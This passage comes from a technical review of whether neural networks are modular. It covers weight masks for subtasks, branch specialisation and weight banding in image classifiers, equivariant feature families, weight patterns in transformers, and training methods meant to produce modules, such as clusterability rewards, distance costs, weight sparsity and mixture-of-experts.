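Duplicate neurons could explain some of these results, since a group of copies would be coherent and perhaps important. Hod and colleagues argue that copies are not the whole explanation, because clustering by activity should group copies more easily than clustering by weights, yet the activity-based clusters were not reliably more important or coherent. They also report that specialisation persisted in networks trained without regularisation, which should contain fewer copies. This second argument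 is hard to assess because the paper's figures for these networks' lesion and visualisation results are identical, presumably by mistake.

### Learning a mask for each subtask

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) started with a subtask and searched for the weights that a trained network needs to perform it. They looked at weights rather than neurons because two computations can pass through the same neuron and still use different connections.

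Their method keeps the network's weights fixed and learns a mask, a list of which weights to keep and which to set to zero. Each weight i has an adjustable number l_i, and the chance of keeping the weight is

σ(l_i) = 1 / (1 + e^(−l_i))

This chance starts at 0.9. At each training step, the method draws random masks from these probabilities, runs the masked network on examples of the subtask and adjusts the l_i to reduce

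subtask error + α Σ_i l_i

The second term pushes every weight towards removal, so a weight is kept only if removing it would noticeably increase the error. The choice between keeping and removing a weight is abrupt and has no useful gradient, so the method uses the gradient of a smooth approximation. At the end, it keeps every weight whose probability is above one half. The mask must keep or remove each weight entirely, because a mask that could rescale weights might change what the network computes.

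If the penalty strength, α, is too low, unnecessary weights survive and the subtasks seem to share more weights than they do, while too high a value removes weights that the subtask needs. Csordás and colleagues chose α by training a mask on the full task, raising α until performance began to fall and then reducing it slightly.

### Specialisation without reuse

They used the masks to test for two properties, specialisation and reuse. A network specialises if it uses different weights for very different functions. It reuses a module if it performs the same function in two places with the same weights. Engineers normally want both. For example, a program might have separate routines for adding and multiplying, and call the adding routine wherever it needs a sum.

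To test specialisation, they trained networks to add or multiply two two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input specified which one to perform. To test reuse, they trained networks to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs. In both experiments, they learned a mask for each operation, then removed the weights in that mask and tested the remaining network. The table gives the results for feedforward networks, in which activity passes through the layers once. Before the weights were removed, all of these networks had accuracy at or near 100 per cent.

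| Weights removed | Accuracy on first operation | Accuracy on second operation |
|---|---|---|
| those for addition | addition 13% | multiplication 69% |
| those for multiplication | addition 20% | multiplication 17% |
| those for a + b | a + b 20% | c + d 94% |
| those for c + d | a + b 92% | c + d 21% |

The two sums showed a clear double dissociation, even though they are the same operation. Addition and multiplication did not, because removing the multiplication weights ruined both. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, and the two shared many weights in the input and output layers. In LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, removing either operation's weights left accuracy on both at 6 per cent or less.

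Csordás and colleagues conclude that typical networks develop specialised subnetworks but do not reuse them. Their evidence is stronger for the lack of reuse. For specialisation, they found that the hidden layers shared fewer weights than the inputs and outputs did, and that the feedforward network, when left with only its addition weights, added the numbers even when the input specified multiplication. But addition and multiplication were far from independent.

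One objection to the reuse result is that the sums have separate inputs and outputs, so removing the weights for a + b also disconnects a and b. Csordás and colleagues repeated the test, removing weights only from the hidden layers and keeping the input and output weights that the full task needed. Without the hidden weights for a + b, the feedforward network scored 7 per cent on that sum and 62 per cent on the other, a less clean but still large separation. They also checked that their method could detect sharing. When they edited a network so that its hidden layers received both sums in identical form, the masks overlapped almost perfectly.

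A network that does not reuse its adder has to learn addition twice, because training the weights that compute a + b does not improve the separate weights that compute c + d. This takes more data and more weights, and the network may also generalise less well. Suppose a network has to compute a × b and (c + d) × e, with all five inputs drawn from the same range. A shared multiplier would be trained on larger numbers in the second expression, where one factor is a sum, and could then handle larger values of a in the first.

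The network probably learns duplicate adders because sharing one would require routing. It would have to bring both pairs of numbers to the same adder in the same format, then send each answer to the right output. In a standard network, the weights that move information also transform it, and nothing in training rewards separating the two operations. Learning a second adder is apparently easier. Having to do both sums at once doesn't fully explain the duplication, since LSTMs that received one pair at a time also learned separate weights.

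The same thing happened when they trained one network on a series of MNIST tasks that differed only in how the pixels were scrambled. New tasks shared less than 20 per cent of their weights with earlier ones until the network began to run out of unused weights, even though a new first layer could have undone each scrambling and left the later layers free for reuse. A related failure occurred in transformers trained on school mathematics, where masks learned on easy questions removed weights needed for hard questions that follow the same rules.

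For image classification, Csordás and colleagues trained a mask on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested which abilities the network lost. They kept the weights leading into the missing class's output, so that any loss would come from the layers that detect features. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60 per cent in a small convolutional network, and by almost 100 per cent for some classes in ResNet-110, a much deeper network. Accuracy on the other classes fell only slightly. Without its aeroplane weights, the small network tended to label aeroplanes as birds or ships, probably because all three often appear against a blue background.

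Hod and colleagues found almost no class-specific clusters, but the two results are compatible. The weights needed for only one class may be scattered across many neurons, so a clustering algorithm would not group them. The masks may also exaggerate the separation. A network shown only nine classes makes fewer errors if it never answers "aeroplane", so mask training may remove some weights that promote this answer even if they are useful elsewhere.

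### Grouping neurons by causes or by effects

*Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) defines a module as a cluster of neurons with similar functions. The paper uses two upstream and two downstream measures of similarity, each with and without a correction for differences in scale, for a total of eight. Upstream measures compare what drives the neurons, for example whether their activity rises and falls together across images. Downstream measures compare how the neurons affect the output, for example whether small changes in their activity shift the class scores in similar ways.

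They then divided each layer into the clusters with the highest Q, the modularity score that Béna and Goodman applied to connections. With similarities in place of connections, the general formula is

Q = Σ_c (e_c − a_c²)

Here e_c is the share of all similarity that falls between neurons within cluster c. The term a_c is the total similarity of the cluster's neurons, including their similarity to neurons in other clusters, divided by the same total for all neurons. Its square is the share expected within the cluster if similarity were distributed at random while each neuron's total stayed the same.

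For example, take four neurons in two pairs, with a similarity of 0.8 within each pair and 0.1 between any two neurons from different pairs. The similarities sum to 2 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.1 = 2. Each pair has an e_c of 0.4 and an a_c of 0.5, so Q is 2 × (0.4 − 0.25) = 0.3. Putting all four neurons in one cluster gives a Q of 0. Béna and Goodman's formula for two equal halves follows from the same definition. Unlike the n-cut, Q includes a null model, though Lange and colleagues acknowledge that a null model designed for random connections may not suit functional similarity.

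Researchers trained 270 small networks on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and analysed the 249 that reached 80 per cent accuracy. Upstream measures, which group neurons by what they respond to, mostly agreed with one another about which neurons belonged together. So did downstream measures, which group neurons by their effects, but the two types agreed little with each other. They can differ because neurons that respond to the same feature can have different effects. For example, two neurons might both respond to a closed loop at the bottom of a digit, while one raises the score for 6 and the other lowers the score for 7.

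Training brought the upstream and downstream groupings only slightly closer together. It created the agreement among upstream measures, but much of the agreement among downstream measures already existed in untrained networks. Researchers who claim that a cluster has one function therefore need to specify whether they mean a common input or a common effect, since evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

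Dropout raised Q more than any other form of regularisation, especially on the upstream measures, although Lange and colleagues had expected it to reduce modularity. The number of clusters hardly changed, but the neurons within each cluster became near-copies of one another, perhaps so that one could replace another that was switched off during training. L2 regularisation also unexpectedly raised Q, and L1 regularisation had a weaker effect than predicted.

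The dropout result could explain why image classifiers trained with dropout have low n-cuts. Copies have similar connections, so they would cluster in the weights as well. Lange and colleagues did not test this directly, but if this is right, some of the strongest clustering in those networks reflects redundancy more than separate functions.

### Spare pathways and new solutions

Redundancy can also hide a group's function from a lesion test. In the Fashion-MNIST network, removing one first-layer subcluster lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, and removing one second-layer subcluster lowered it by 3.5. Removing both lowered it by about 20 points, more than twice the sum. Each removal apparently did limited damage only because the other group still worked, so a researcher who removed one group at a time would underestimate the importance of both. Testing pairs helps, but the number of combinations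 grows quickly, and a function with three or more backups could still go unnoticed.

Masks have a similar weakness: they identify weights that are sufficient for a task, but other weights may be sufficient too. Csordás and colleagues repeated the two-sums experiment on hidden layers, this time leaving every input and output weight in place. The network then scored around 90 per cent on both sums, including the one whose hidden weights they had removed. It evidently contained several subnetworks that could do the same sum, and the mask had selected only one of them.

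A more basic worry is that mask training might create a solution that the network never used. Other researchers have made networks with random weights perform well on simple tasks just by choosing which weights to delete. Csordás and colleagues tested for this by masking only the early layers or only the late ones. If the mask had created a new computation, the masked layers should no longer work with the unmasked ones. Accuracy fell only slightly in nearly every case. The exception was a large network for the two sums, where they suspect that masking cut some of the spare pathways in two. Béna and Goodman found that their masks performed substantially better in trained networks than in random ones. These checks make an invented solution less likely for the networks tested, but each new use of the method needs its own checks.

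### Tests on larger models

Later work partly confirms that networks specialise. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) applied masks to larger vision models, including ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, and to BERT-Small, a language model. In one task, a model saw four images, each containing two shapes, and had to pick the odd one out. In three of the images, one shape was inside the other and touching it. A model could solve this by checking "inside" and "touching" separately, or by memorising what the correct combination looks like.

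For each check, the researchers learned a mask that selects weights, then tested both the selected weights and the rest of the network. If the model checks the two properties separately, the weights for "inside" should handle that property and fail on "touching", and the network without them should handle "touching" and fail on "inside". Many models showed this pattern to some degree, though most did not separate the two checks completely. Language models pretrained on general text separated their subtasks more consistently. The researchers trained the vision models without dropout because dropout makes networks more robust to losing a subnetwork, which would have made the separation harder to see.

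These models are still small by current standards, and the tasks were built from two clear parts. Lepori and colleagues did not test reuse, so their results do not show whether larger models still learn the same operation twice.

The evidence that clusters in the weights have distinct functions is weaker. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that forcing a network's weights into clusters reduced its accuracy and did not give the clusters meaningful roles. Ablation studies of language models usually start by selecting neurons that matter for a task, so they test whether functional modules exist but not whether clusters in the weights would reveal them.

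## Specialised branches and banded weights in image models

The clustering studies used an algorithm to find groups in the weights. Two articles from April 2021 in *Distill*, an online journal, describe patterns that a person can see by plotting an image classifier's neurons or weights. *Branch Specialization*, by Voss and colleagues, reports that neurons with related functions collect in the same branch of a layer. *Weight Banding*, by Petrov, Voss and colleagues, describes stripes in the filters of an entire layer.

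### Neurons that gather in branches

A branch is a sequence of layers that runs alongside others and cannot use their outputs until they rejoin. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has two branches in its first two layers because its designers trained it on two processors. They noticed that one branch had learned black-and-white Gabor filters, which respond to fine stripes at a particular angle, while the other had learned to detect broad areas of colour. Voss and colleagues found that this division continues in the second layer.

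InceptionV1 has nine blocks, each with four branches that differ in filter size. The branch with 5-by-5 filters is the smallest and often the most specialised. In the layer mixed3a, it has 32 of the 256 neurons, including all nine that distinguish black-and-white areas from coloured ones. In the next layer, mixed3b, it has 96 of the 480 neurons, including all 30 that respond to curves and related shapes, such as circles and spirals.

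If training placed features on neurons at random, the chance that all n features of one type would land in a branch with a share s of the neurons would be about sⁿ:

(32/256)⁹ ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁹ and (96/480)³⁰ ≈ 1 × 10⁻²¹

These figures agree with the article's bounds of 1 in 10⁸ and 1 in 10²⁰. They somewhat overstate the evidence against chance, because the researchers chose the categories after looking at the neurons. But even if the researchers had chosen from a thousand combinations of category and branch, chance would still be a very poor explanation.

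Filter size is a more plausible alternative explanation, since larger filters may suit curves. Voss and colleagues reply that mixed3a and mixed3b contain similar features at the same scale, yet the 5-by-5 branch has no curve detectors in mixed3a and no colour detectors in mixed3b. AlexNet's two branches also specialise despite having the same design, which supports their argument.

The evidence is weaker elsewhere. The 5-by-5 branch of the following layer, mixed4a, seems to favour complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry, but the researchers had not classified all of that layer's neurons and could not calculate odds. They also saw dozens of small clusters in AlexNet's later layers, but could not confidently distinguish them from noise.

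AlexNet's division between colour and black-and-white is the most consistent result. It reappeared when the researchers retrained AlexNet, when they split the first layers of other architectures in two, and when they trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. They had only anecdotal evidence that other specialisations recur.

They suggest that a feedback loop explains this. If the first half of a branch happens to detect fragments of curves, the second half can easily build curve detectors from them, and training then improves the fragment detection that those curve detectors use. Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, later analysed how gradient descent, the standard training procedure, produces specialisation. They found that branched image-generating networks separate pictures of animals into channels for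 fur, whiskers and spots.

### The same division without branches

Branches may only reveal an organisation that ordinary layers already have. To check, Voss and colleagues examined the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches. They ignored the weights' signs and applied singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into patterns ordered by how much of the matrix each accounts for. Every neuron has a value in each pattern, and neurons with similar connections have similar values. For the four-neuron network in the n-cut example, the decomposition gives the same two patterns as spectral clustering, which then uses them to group the neurons.

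In InceptionV1, the main pattern separated colour neurons from black-and-white ones. A second pattern seemed to order neurons by frequency, meaning how fine a texture they respond to. The researchers found the colour division again in a copy trained on photographs of places. They predicted that a layer with more than two branches would also divide by frequency, and trained a small network with four branches in its first layer. The branches specialised in high-frequency black-and-white, medium-frequency mostly black-and-white, medium-frequency colour, and low-frequency colour features. This successful prediction is better evidence than the plots, which the researchers interpreted by eye and did not compare with shuffled weights.

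The experiment covers only the first two layers. In his 2023 note, Olah wrote that branch specialisation breaks down in later layers, probably because superposition scatters related features across neurons to limit interference.

Sparse autoencoders can be used to test this explanation. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained one on all the branches of mixed3b together. Curve detectors were again among the features most concentrated in the 5-by-5 branch. But even the most concentrated feature had only about 80 per cent of its weight there, and many features were spread across branches, so the division between branches is only partial for features, although it looked absolute for neurons.

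Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, found that the 5-by-5 branch favoured animal features, such as particular poses or breeds of dog, in most of the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e. In mixed4d, the features for animal parts mostly had 40 to 60 per cent of their size in that branch. If size means the length of the feature's vector, these figures overstate the concentration, because a random direction would have about 35 per cent of its size (√(1/8) ≈ 0.35) in a branch with one-eighth of the neurons. Bozoukov gives examples and not a full count, so it remains uncertain how much organisation superposition was hiding.

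### Stripes in the last layer

Petrov and colleagues plotted the weights at each position in each neuron's filter, reducing the previous layer's channels to three colours. In the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, the plots showed horizontal stripes, because a filter's weights were similar within each row but differed between rows. Schubert, who discovered the stripes, first thought they were a bug. The stripes are unrelated to bands of adjacent layers that share a role.

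AlexNet has no stripes and no global average pooling, a step that replaces each feature's activations across the image with their average. The average doesn't record where the feature appeared. A picture of sky above grass and the same picture upside down would have the same averages for sky and for grass. But a filter that responds only to sky directly above grass would have a high average for the first picture and a low one for the second. Petrov and colleagues therefore proposed that the stripes preserve information about vertical position that pooling would otherwise remove.

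They tested this on a simplified network that reliably developed stripes.

| Change to the network or data | Stripes in the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|
| none | horizontal |
| images rotated by 90 degrees | vertical |
| pooling removed | none |
| pooling only along each row | none, but clear stripes one layer earlier |

Photographs have a consistent top and bottom, and rotating them rotates the stripes, which shows that the stripes depend on the data. The result without pooling fits the explanation but is harder to interpret, because that network had 49 times as many weights in its final layer and overfitted. Pooling along rows leaves vertical position available to the final layer, so the explanation predicts no stripes. The researchers were surprised to find them one layer earlier.

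They then repeated the two main interventions on InceptionV1, ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Rotating the images turned the stripes in all three networks, but removing pooling did not eliminate them in VGG-19. The evidence linking stripes to image orientation is therefore stronger than the evidence linking them to pooling. The researchers did not determine whether stripes are good for a network, since the network might be able to carry the same information more efficiently in another way.

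### Families of features

Much of the regularity in a network is repetition. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, found that many neurons in InceptionV1 are transformed copies of one another. For example, curve detectors come in ten orientations and circle detectors in many sizes, with larger ones in later layers. Other families vary in hue, and some dog-snout detectors come in mirrored pairs.

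The mathematical name for this property is equivariance. A function f is equivariant if transforming its input has the same effect as transforming its output:

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

Here x is a patch of an image, f(x) is the list of the ten curve detectors' activations, and g is a rotation by 36 degrees. Rotating the patch moves each activation approximately to the next detector in the list. Researchers checked this by rotating images that activate one curve detector and confirming that the others responded in turn.

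The weights follow the same rule. Take four curve detectors in one layer, 90 degrees apart, and four in a later layer. Each later detector receives excitation from the earlier one with the same orientation and inhibition from the one with the opposite orientation. With made-up sizes, the weights are

[[2, 0, −1, 0], [0, 2, 0, −1], [−1, 0, 2, 0], [0, −1, 0, 2]]

One rule replaces these 16 entries: the weight is 2 if the orientations match, −1 if they are opposite and 0 otherwise. More generally, the weight from a to b equals the weight from T(a) to T(b) for any transformation T in the family. For two families of ten, 100 connections reduce to ten values, one for each difference in angle. The neurons themselves also need only one description, with the angle as a parameter. (In the real network each connection is a small grid of weights, which rotates as well.)

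A family isn't a structural module. If we ignore signs in the example, the detectors at 0 and 180 degrees have no connections to those at 90 and 270. The best two-way division therefore splits the family in half, with an n-cut of zero. A clustering algorithm would miss the regularity that makes these weights easy to describe.

Olah and colleagues tested their account by training a network in which half the neurons had to come in sets of 16 rotated copies. Its accuracy was terrible because they had not tuned it, but it learned recognisable versions of InceptionV1's families, including detectors for curves, object boundaries and fur. They also note that finding families takes a lot of manual work and that a rule can hide exceptions, such as a neuron with slightly different connections. Some families are missing copies. A few of these gaps may come from looking only at neurons, because Gorton's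 sparse autoencoder found curve detectors at orientations that no single neuron covered.

### Regular weight patterns in transformers

Olah suggests that language models may contain a family of neurons that each respond to a particular token in a particular language. More recently, researchers studying transformers have mostly looked for regularities in whole weight matrices instead.

Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, studied the matrix W that an attention head uses to score how relevant token j is to token i:

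score = x_iᵀ W x_j

They showed mathematically that the training objective should shape W. Models such as BERT learn to fill in a missing word from the words on both sides, so each word in a pair helps to predict the other. This pushes W towards symmetry, where swapping the two tokens leaves the score unchanged. Models such as GPT predict each word only from earlier ones, which produces a few columns of W with much larger weights than the rest. They found this contrast across many models of text, images and audio. Both patterns were absent at first and grew during training. Starting with symmetric matrices also helped BERT-like models learn faster and more accurately.

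Garbers and Oh (2026), in *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining*, compared eleven GPT-2-style models trained on different languages and texts. In the matrices that write to the residual stream, the total size of the weights rose almost linearly with depth, and in the last few layers the weights also became concentrated in fewer directions. Garbers and Oh then initialized new networks with random weights that followed both trends. After training, these networks had perplexities (a measure of prediction error) of 21.93 to 22.24, slightly worse than the 21.68 of a network with standard initial weights. They ran each version only once, so the small differences mean little, but copying the pattern brought no clear benefit. The pattern seems to be a by-product of what training puts into the weights rather than an aid to learning.

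Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) make the largest claim about shared patterns in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*. They analysed more than 1,200 models and argue that, within one architecture, the weights of each layer lie close to a small set of shared directions. They extracted 16 directions per layer from about 500 image transformers, then rebuilt five other models using only those directions. Average accuracy fell from 91.3 to 87.8 per cent.

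Much of this evidence has a simpler explanation, because models with the same starting point may well change in similar directions. The 500 Mistral models are small task-specific adjustments to one base model, and the LLaMA and Flan-T5 sets are also fine-tuned from common bases. Even among the Mistral adjustments, directions drawn from 50 of them rebuilt unseen ones poorly, scoring 55.8 against 73.7 for the originals. Directions drawn from 450 scored 72.3.

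Nine ResNet-50 image classifiers, each trained from scratch on a different dataset, provide a better test. Rebuilding a held-out model from directions taken from the others gave an average accuracy of 77.9 per cent, compared with 81.0 originally. But Kaushik and colleagues compared only the spatial shape of each filter, which for a 3-by-3 filter is a list of nine numbers. Many of ResNet-50's filters are 1-by-1, so a single direction describes them perfectly. The test shows that filters have similar shapes across models, but not that the models connect their channels in similar ways.

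*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) gives a reason to expect they do not. It found that in small transformers, the largest being the 70-million-parameter Pythia, two training runs learn the same features except for a rotation of the activation space. The raw weights look different, but the activations match once researchers undo the rotation. The trends that Garbers and Oh found can still hold across runs because rotation does not change a matrix's total size or how concentrated it is.

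### Learned function or architecture

The best way to tell where a pattern comes from is to change the architecture and the data separately. Convolution guarantees that a curve detector works at every position in an image, but nothing in InceptionV1's design requires copies at other orientations, so training must produce them. Branches set the boundaries between groups of neurons, and training determines what each group does. Stripes form only when something makes it useful to preserve vertical position, usually pooling, and the photographs determine their direction. Symmetry in attention depends on the training objective and is weak evidence of what any one head does.

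Some weight patterns reflect learned content more directly. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) derives formulas for a transformer's weights based on three statistics of its training text. Roughly, these statistics measure which tokens follow one another, which are interchangeable and which share a context. The paper's evidence comes from toy transformers and real language models.

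Similarity between models is weaker evidence of learning, because architecture and image statistics can produce some similarity on their own. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found that even untrained image networks share dimensions in their activations far more than expected by chance.

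## Networks trained to be modular

The networks described so far developed modules, if at all, as a by-product of learning a task. Researchers can also change the training to produce modules, then check whether the resulting network is easier to understand. Comparing it with an ordinary network gives some idea of how much the lack of modules hinders interpretation.

### Rewarding weights inside clusters

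Golechha and colleagues measure modularity one weight matrix at a time. They divide the neurons on each side of the matrix into k clusters, match each cluster on one side with a cluster on the other, and calculate the share of the squared weight that lies within matched clusters:

C = Σ_matched W_ij² / Σ_all W_ij²

For the matrix [[3, 1], [1, 3]] from the n-cut example, C is (9 + 9)/(9 + 9 + 1 + 1) = 0.9. Without the squares it would be 6/8 = 0.75, so C can be high even when clusters share many weak connections. For k clusters of equal size, the chance level of C is 1/k.

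In ordinary networks such as a CIFAR-10 classifier, spectral clustering found only highly enmeshed clusters. Grouping neurons by how their weights changed during training helped only slightly. The Pythia-70m results show how little modular structure there was to find and how quickly further training could change it.

| Clusters | C by chance | C in the ordinary model | C after clusterability training |
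|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

With four or eight clusters, the division was no better than a random one. The last column comes from fine-tuning the model for two passes through the data with a reward for clusterability:

loss = prediction error − λC

Here λ sets how much weight clusterability gets relative to accuracy. Golechha and colleagues tried starting from the clusters their algorithm had found, but the advantage of doing so disappeared during training. They therefore divided each layer into equal blocks of neighbouring neurons. Because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary, training still determines what each block computes.

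They used the method on small image classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10, a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113, and the language models GPT-2 small and Pythia-70m. They report no loss of performance. The addition transformer solved its task even with every component completely clustered. The CIFAR-10 result is harder to judge because accuracy was probably measured on training images. The clustered network classified over 95 per cent of each class correctly, which a network with one convolutional layer would not normally reach on new images.

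To measure the benefit, they pruned each CIFAR-10 network down to the connections it needed for one class at a time. The resulting circuits had 61 per cent more parameters in the ordinary network than in the clustered one. Some of this difference may follow automatically from clusterability training, which pushes the weights between clusters towards zero, so pruning can remove them with almost no effect on performance.

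Golechha and colleagues also argue that clustering leaves fewer features to search for. The number of nearly perpendicular directions, and so of features, that fit in a layer grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Suppose, using a made-up base, that n neurons have room for 1.1ⁿ features. A layer of 100 neurons could then hold about 14,000, but four separate clusters of 25 could hold only about 43 in total, assuming each feature stays within one cluster. This reduction is also a loss of capacity, which would matter most in language models that depend heavily on superposition.

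### What the clusters do

Golechha and colleagues then tested whether each cluster had its own role. They switched off one of the four clusters at a time and, in a second test, all but one. In the clustered CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, and another for recognising deer. In the second version of their paper, they conclude that the clusters specialise by label.

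That version did not run the same test on an ordinary network. The third version does, and finds that groups of neurons in ordinary networks also specialise by label. It therefore concludes that clustered models show no more task specialisation than ordinary ones, although they have smaller circuits. The original observation still stands, but the control shows that clusterability training did not cause it. Any small block of neurons near a classifier's output will probably matter more for some classes than for others.

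The results for GPT-2 are ambiguous. According to the main text, the clustered model usually needs only one or two of its four clusters to predict a word correctly, while the ordinary model often needs three or four. But an appendix defines the same counts as the number of clusters that fail when left on alone. Under that definition, there were many words for which only one of the clustered model's clusters failed, so any of the other three was enough on its own. For those words, the three clusters would be interchangeable rather than specialised.

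The transformer trained to add also shows little sign of a new division of labour. Its representations of numbers had much the same pattern of frequencies as those earlier researchers found in ordinary networks, which suggests that it learned the same algorithm. Clusterability training seems to have changed how the weights are arranged more than what the network computes.

### Charging for long connections

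Brains have a different pressure towards modularity: long nerve fibres take up space and energy. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, imitate this with brain-inspired modular training. They give every neuron a position in space and add a cost to the training objective for each connection, equal to

(A · |x_i − x_j| + y) · |w_ij|

where x_i and x_j are the neurons' positions along their layers, from 0 to 1, y is the distance between layers and A sets the price of sideways distance. With A = 2 and y = 0.5, a weight of 1 costs 0.5 if it runs straight ahead and 2.5 if it crosses the whole layer. If A is zero, only L1 regularisation remains, and sideways distance has no effect.

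Gradient descent can get stuck with two strongly connected neurons at opposite ends of their layers. The method therefore periodically picks the neurons with the largest total weight and swaps each with another in its layer if that shortens the connections. Neurons keep all their weights when they are swapped, so the network's output doesn't change.

The method works well when the task has clear parts. Liu and colleagues trained a network to compute x_2² + sin(πx_4) and (x_1 + x_3)³ at the same time, and a plot of its weights shows two unconnected halves, one for each formula. Another network computed the distance between two points, and the only active neuron in its third layer tracked the quantity under the square root.

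Modules were harder to interpret in a network that added two numbers and kept the remainder after dividing by 59. Three modules formed, and removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100 per cent to between 15 and 34 per cent. Each module probably supplies partial evidence that the output layer adds up. Liu and colleagues instead compare the modules to a majority vote, but a vote among three should still give the right answer without one voter if the other two agree on it. In either case, all three modules contribute to the same calculation, and none has a subtask that a person could name. The layout also varied between runs, and changing the initial weights by about one part in a million was enough to rearrange the connections in the later layers.

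Training for modularity usually reduced performance only slightly. Accuracy fell from 98.5 to 98.0 per cent on MNIST and stayed perfect on addition. Errors on two of the three sets of formulas rose about eightfold and elevenfold, though from very low levels. All the networks were small enough to train on a laptop processor within two hours.

*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tested whether circuits are easier to find in such networks. One task was to find which neurons in an MNIST classifier detect closed loops. An automated search ran the network on a 3, replaced one neuron's activation with its value from a run on an 8, and measured how far the output moved towards the output for the 8. The neurons with the largest effects made up the circuit.

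| Training | Gap between outputs of circuit and full network | Search time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 8.94 | 95.4 |
| L1 regularisation | 2.34 | 94.3 |
| L1 with distance cost | 1.80 | 94.3 |
| L1 with distance cost and swapping | 1.27 | 93.8 |

The full method gave the most faithful circuit, but L1 regularisation alone accounted for most of the improvement. In a second task, detecting straight lines, L1 did nearly as well as the full method, with a gap of 1.38 compared with 1.33. Having few large weights evidently helped more than having them close together. The swaps raised the memory needed for training by about half.

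The search was less than 2 per cent faster in the modular network than in the ordinary one. This is a weak test of how much modules could speed up a search, because this one tried every neuron, whether or not it belonged to a promising module. A top-down search that tested whole modules first might save more time, but Nainani did not try one.

### When separated parts specialise

Béna and Goodman's two-digit networks suggest why separation alone achieves so little. The networks' halves specialised clearly only when almost no connections remained between them. For two equal clusters, Béna and Goodman's measure Q equals C − 0.5, so the clustered Pythia model's C of 0.98 corresponds to a Q of about 0.48. That is just below the level at which two of their three measures of specialisation began to rise. The comparison is loose, since Q here counts connections and C squares their weights, but it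 suggests that a matrix that looks almost perfectly clustered can still allow enough communication to prevent specialisation.

In later experiments, Béna and Goodman found that the inputs also affect specialisation. When each half received only its own digit, specialisation depended mainly on the number of connections between the halves. When both halves received both digits, specialisation was weaker and depended mainly on the size of the halves. They divided the work only when each was too small to recognise both digits. Specialisation was also stronger when one half received digits and the other letters, and when each half had to pass its results through a layer of only five neurons.

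The clusters in GPT-2 are more like the case of shared inputs. The clusterability reward applied to matrices that feed neurons, and attention could still carry information from any part of the text to any cluster. There is little pressure during training for clusters to specialise if each can obtain the information and is large enough to perform most of the computation. Smaller clusters might specialise more, but they would probably reduce accuracy. In the two-digit task, accuracy fell as the halves lost connections, and the networks with the fewest connections were the most specialised.

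### Transformers with very few weights

Another approach is to limit the number of connections and let training determine the groupings. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code at OpenAI. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily spread a feature over many others.

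They tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that performed well with all other nodes fixed at their average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. Disabling a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

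The quotation-mark circuit, with 12 nodes and nine connections, is simple enough to describe completely. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

A circuit for closing nested lists is a stronger test because it led to a surprising prediction. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this error even without pruning, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

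These circuits are easy to read, but they are not isolated. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses only nine. Because most of their connections lead outside the circuit, they fail the test for a structural module. Gao and colleagues found that some nodes kept the same meaning across all the training text, but others took part in unrelated tasks. However, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up, reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

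A weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they expect the method will never reach the most capable models.

### Experts with and without assigned roles

Mixture-of-experts models, which are common among large language models, already have a form of separation. Some of their layers contain many blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Designers do this to save computation, but it also gives researchers predefined groups of neurons to study.

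The boundaries between experts do not guarantee that each expert has one recognisable function. *RouterInterp* (2026) describes an expert in OpenAI's model gpt-oss-20b that handles punctuation, computer code, electronic components, words for injuries and the endings of brand names. Features share this expert much as they share neurons under superposition.

Even a clear routing pattern can make a network look more modular than it is. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) examined Command A+, a 218-billion-parameter model whose router selects eight of 128 experts for each token. The study fixed a map of expert families in advance and tested it by ablation, and most of the apparent modularity disappeared. The router's choice shows which experts process a token, but other experts may be able to do the same work.

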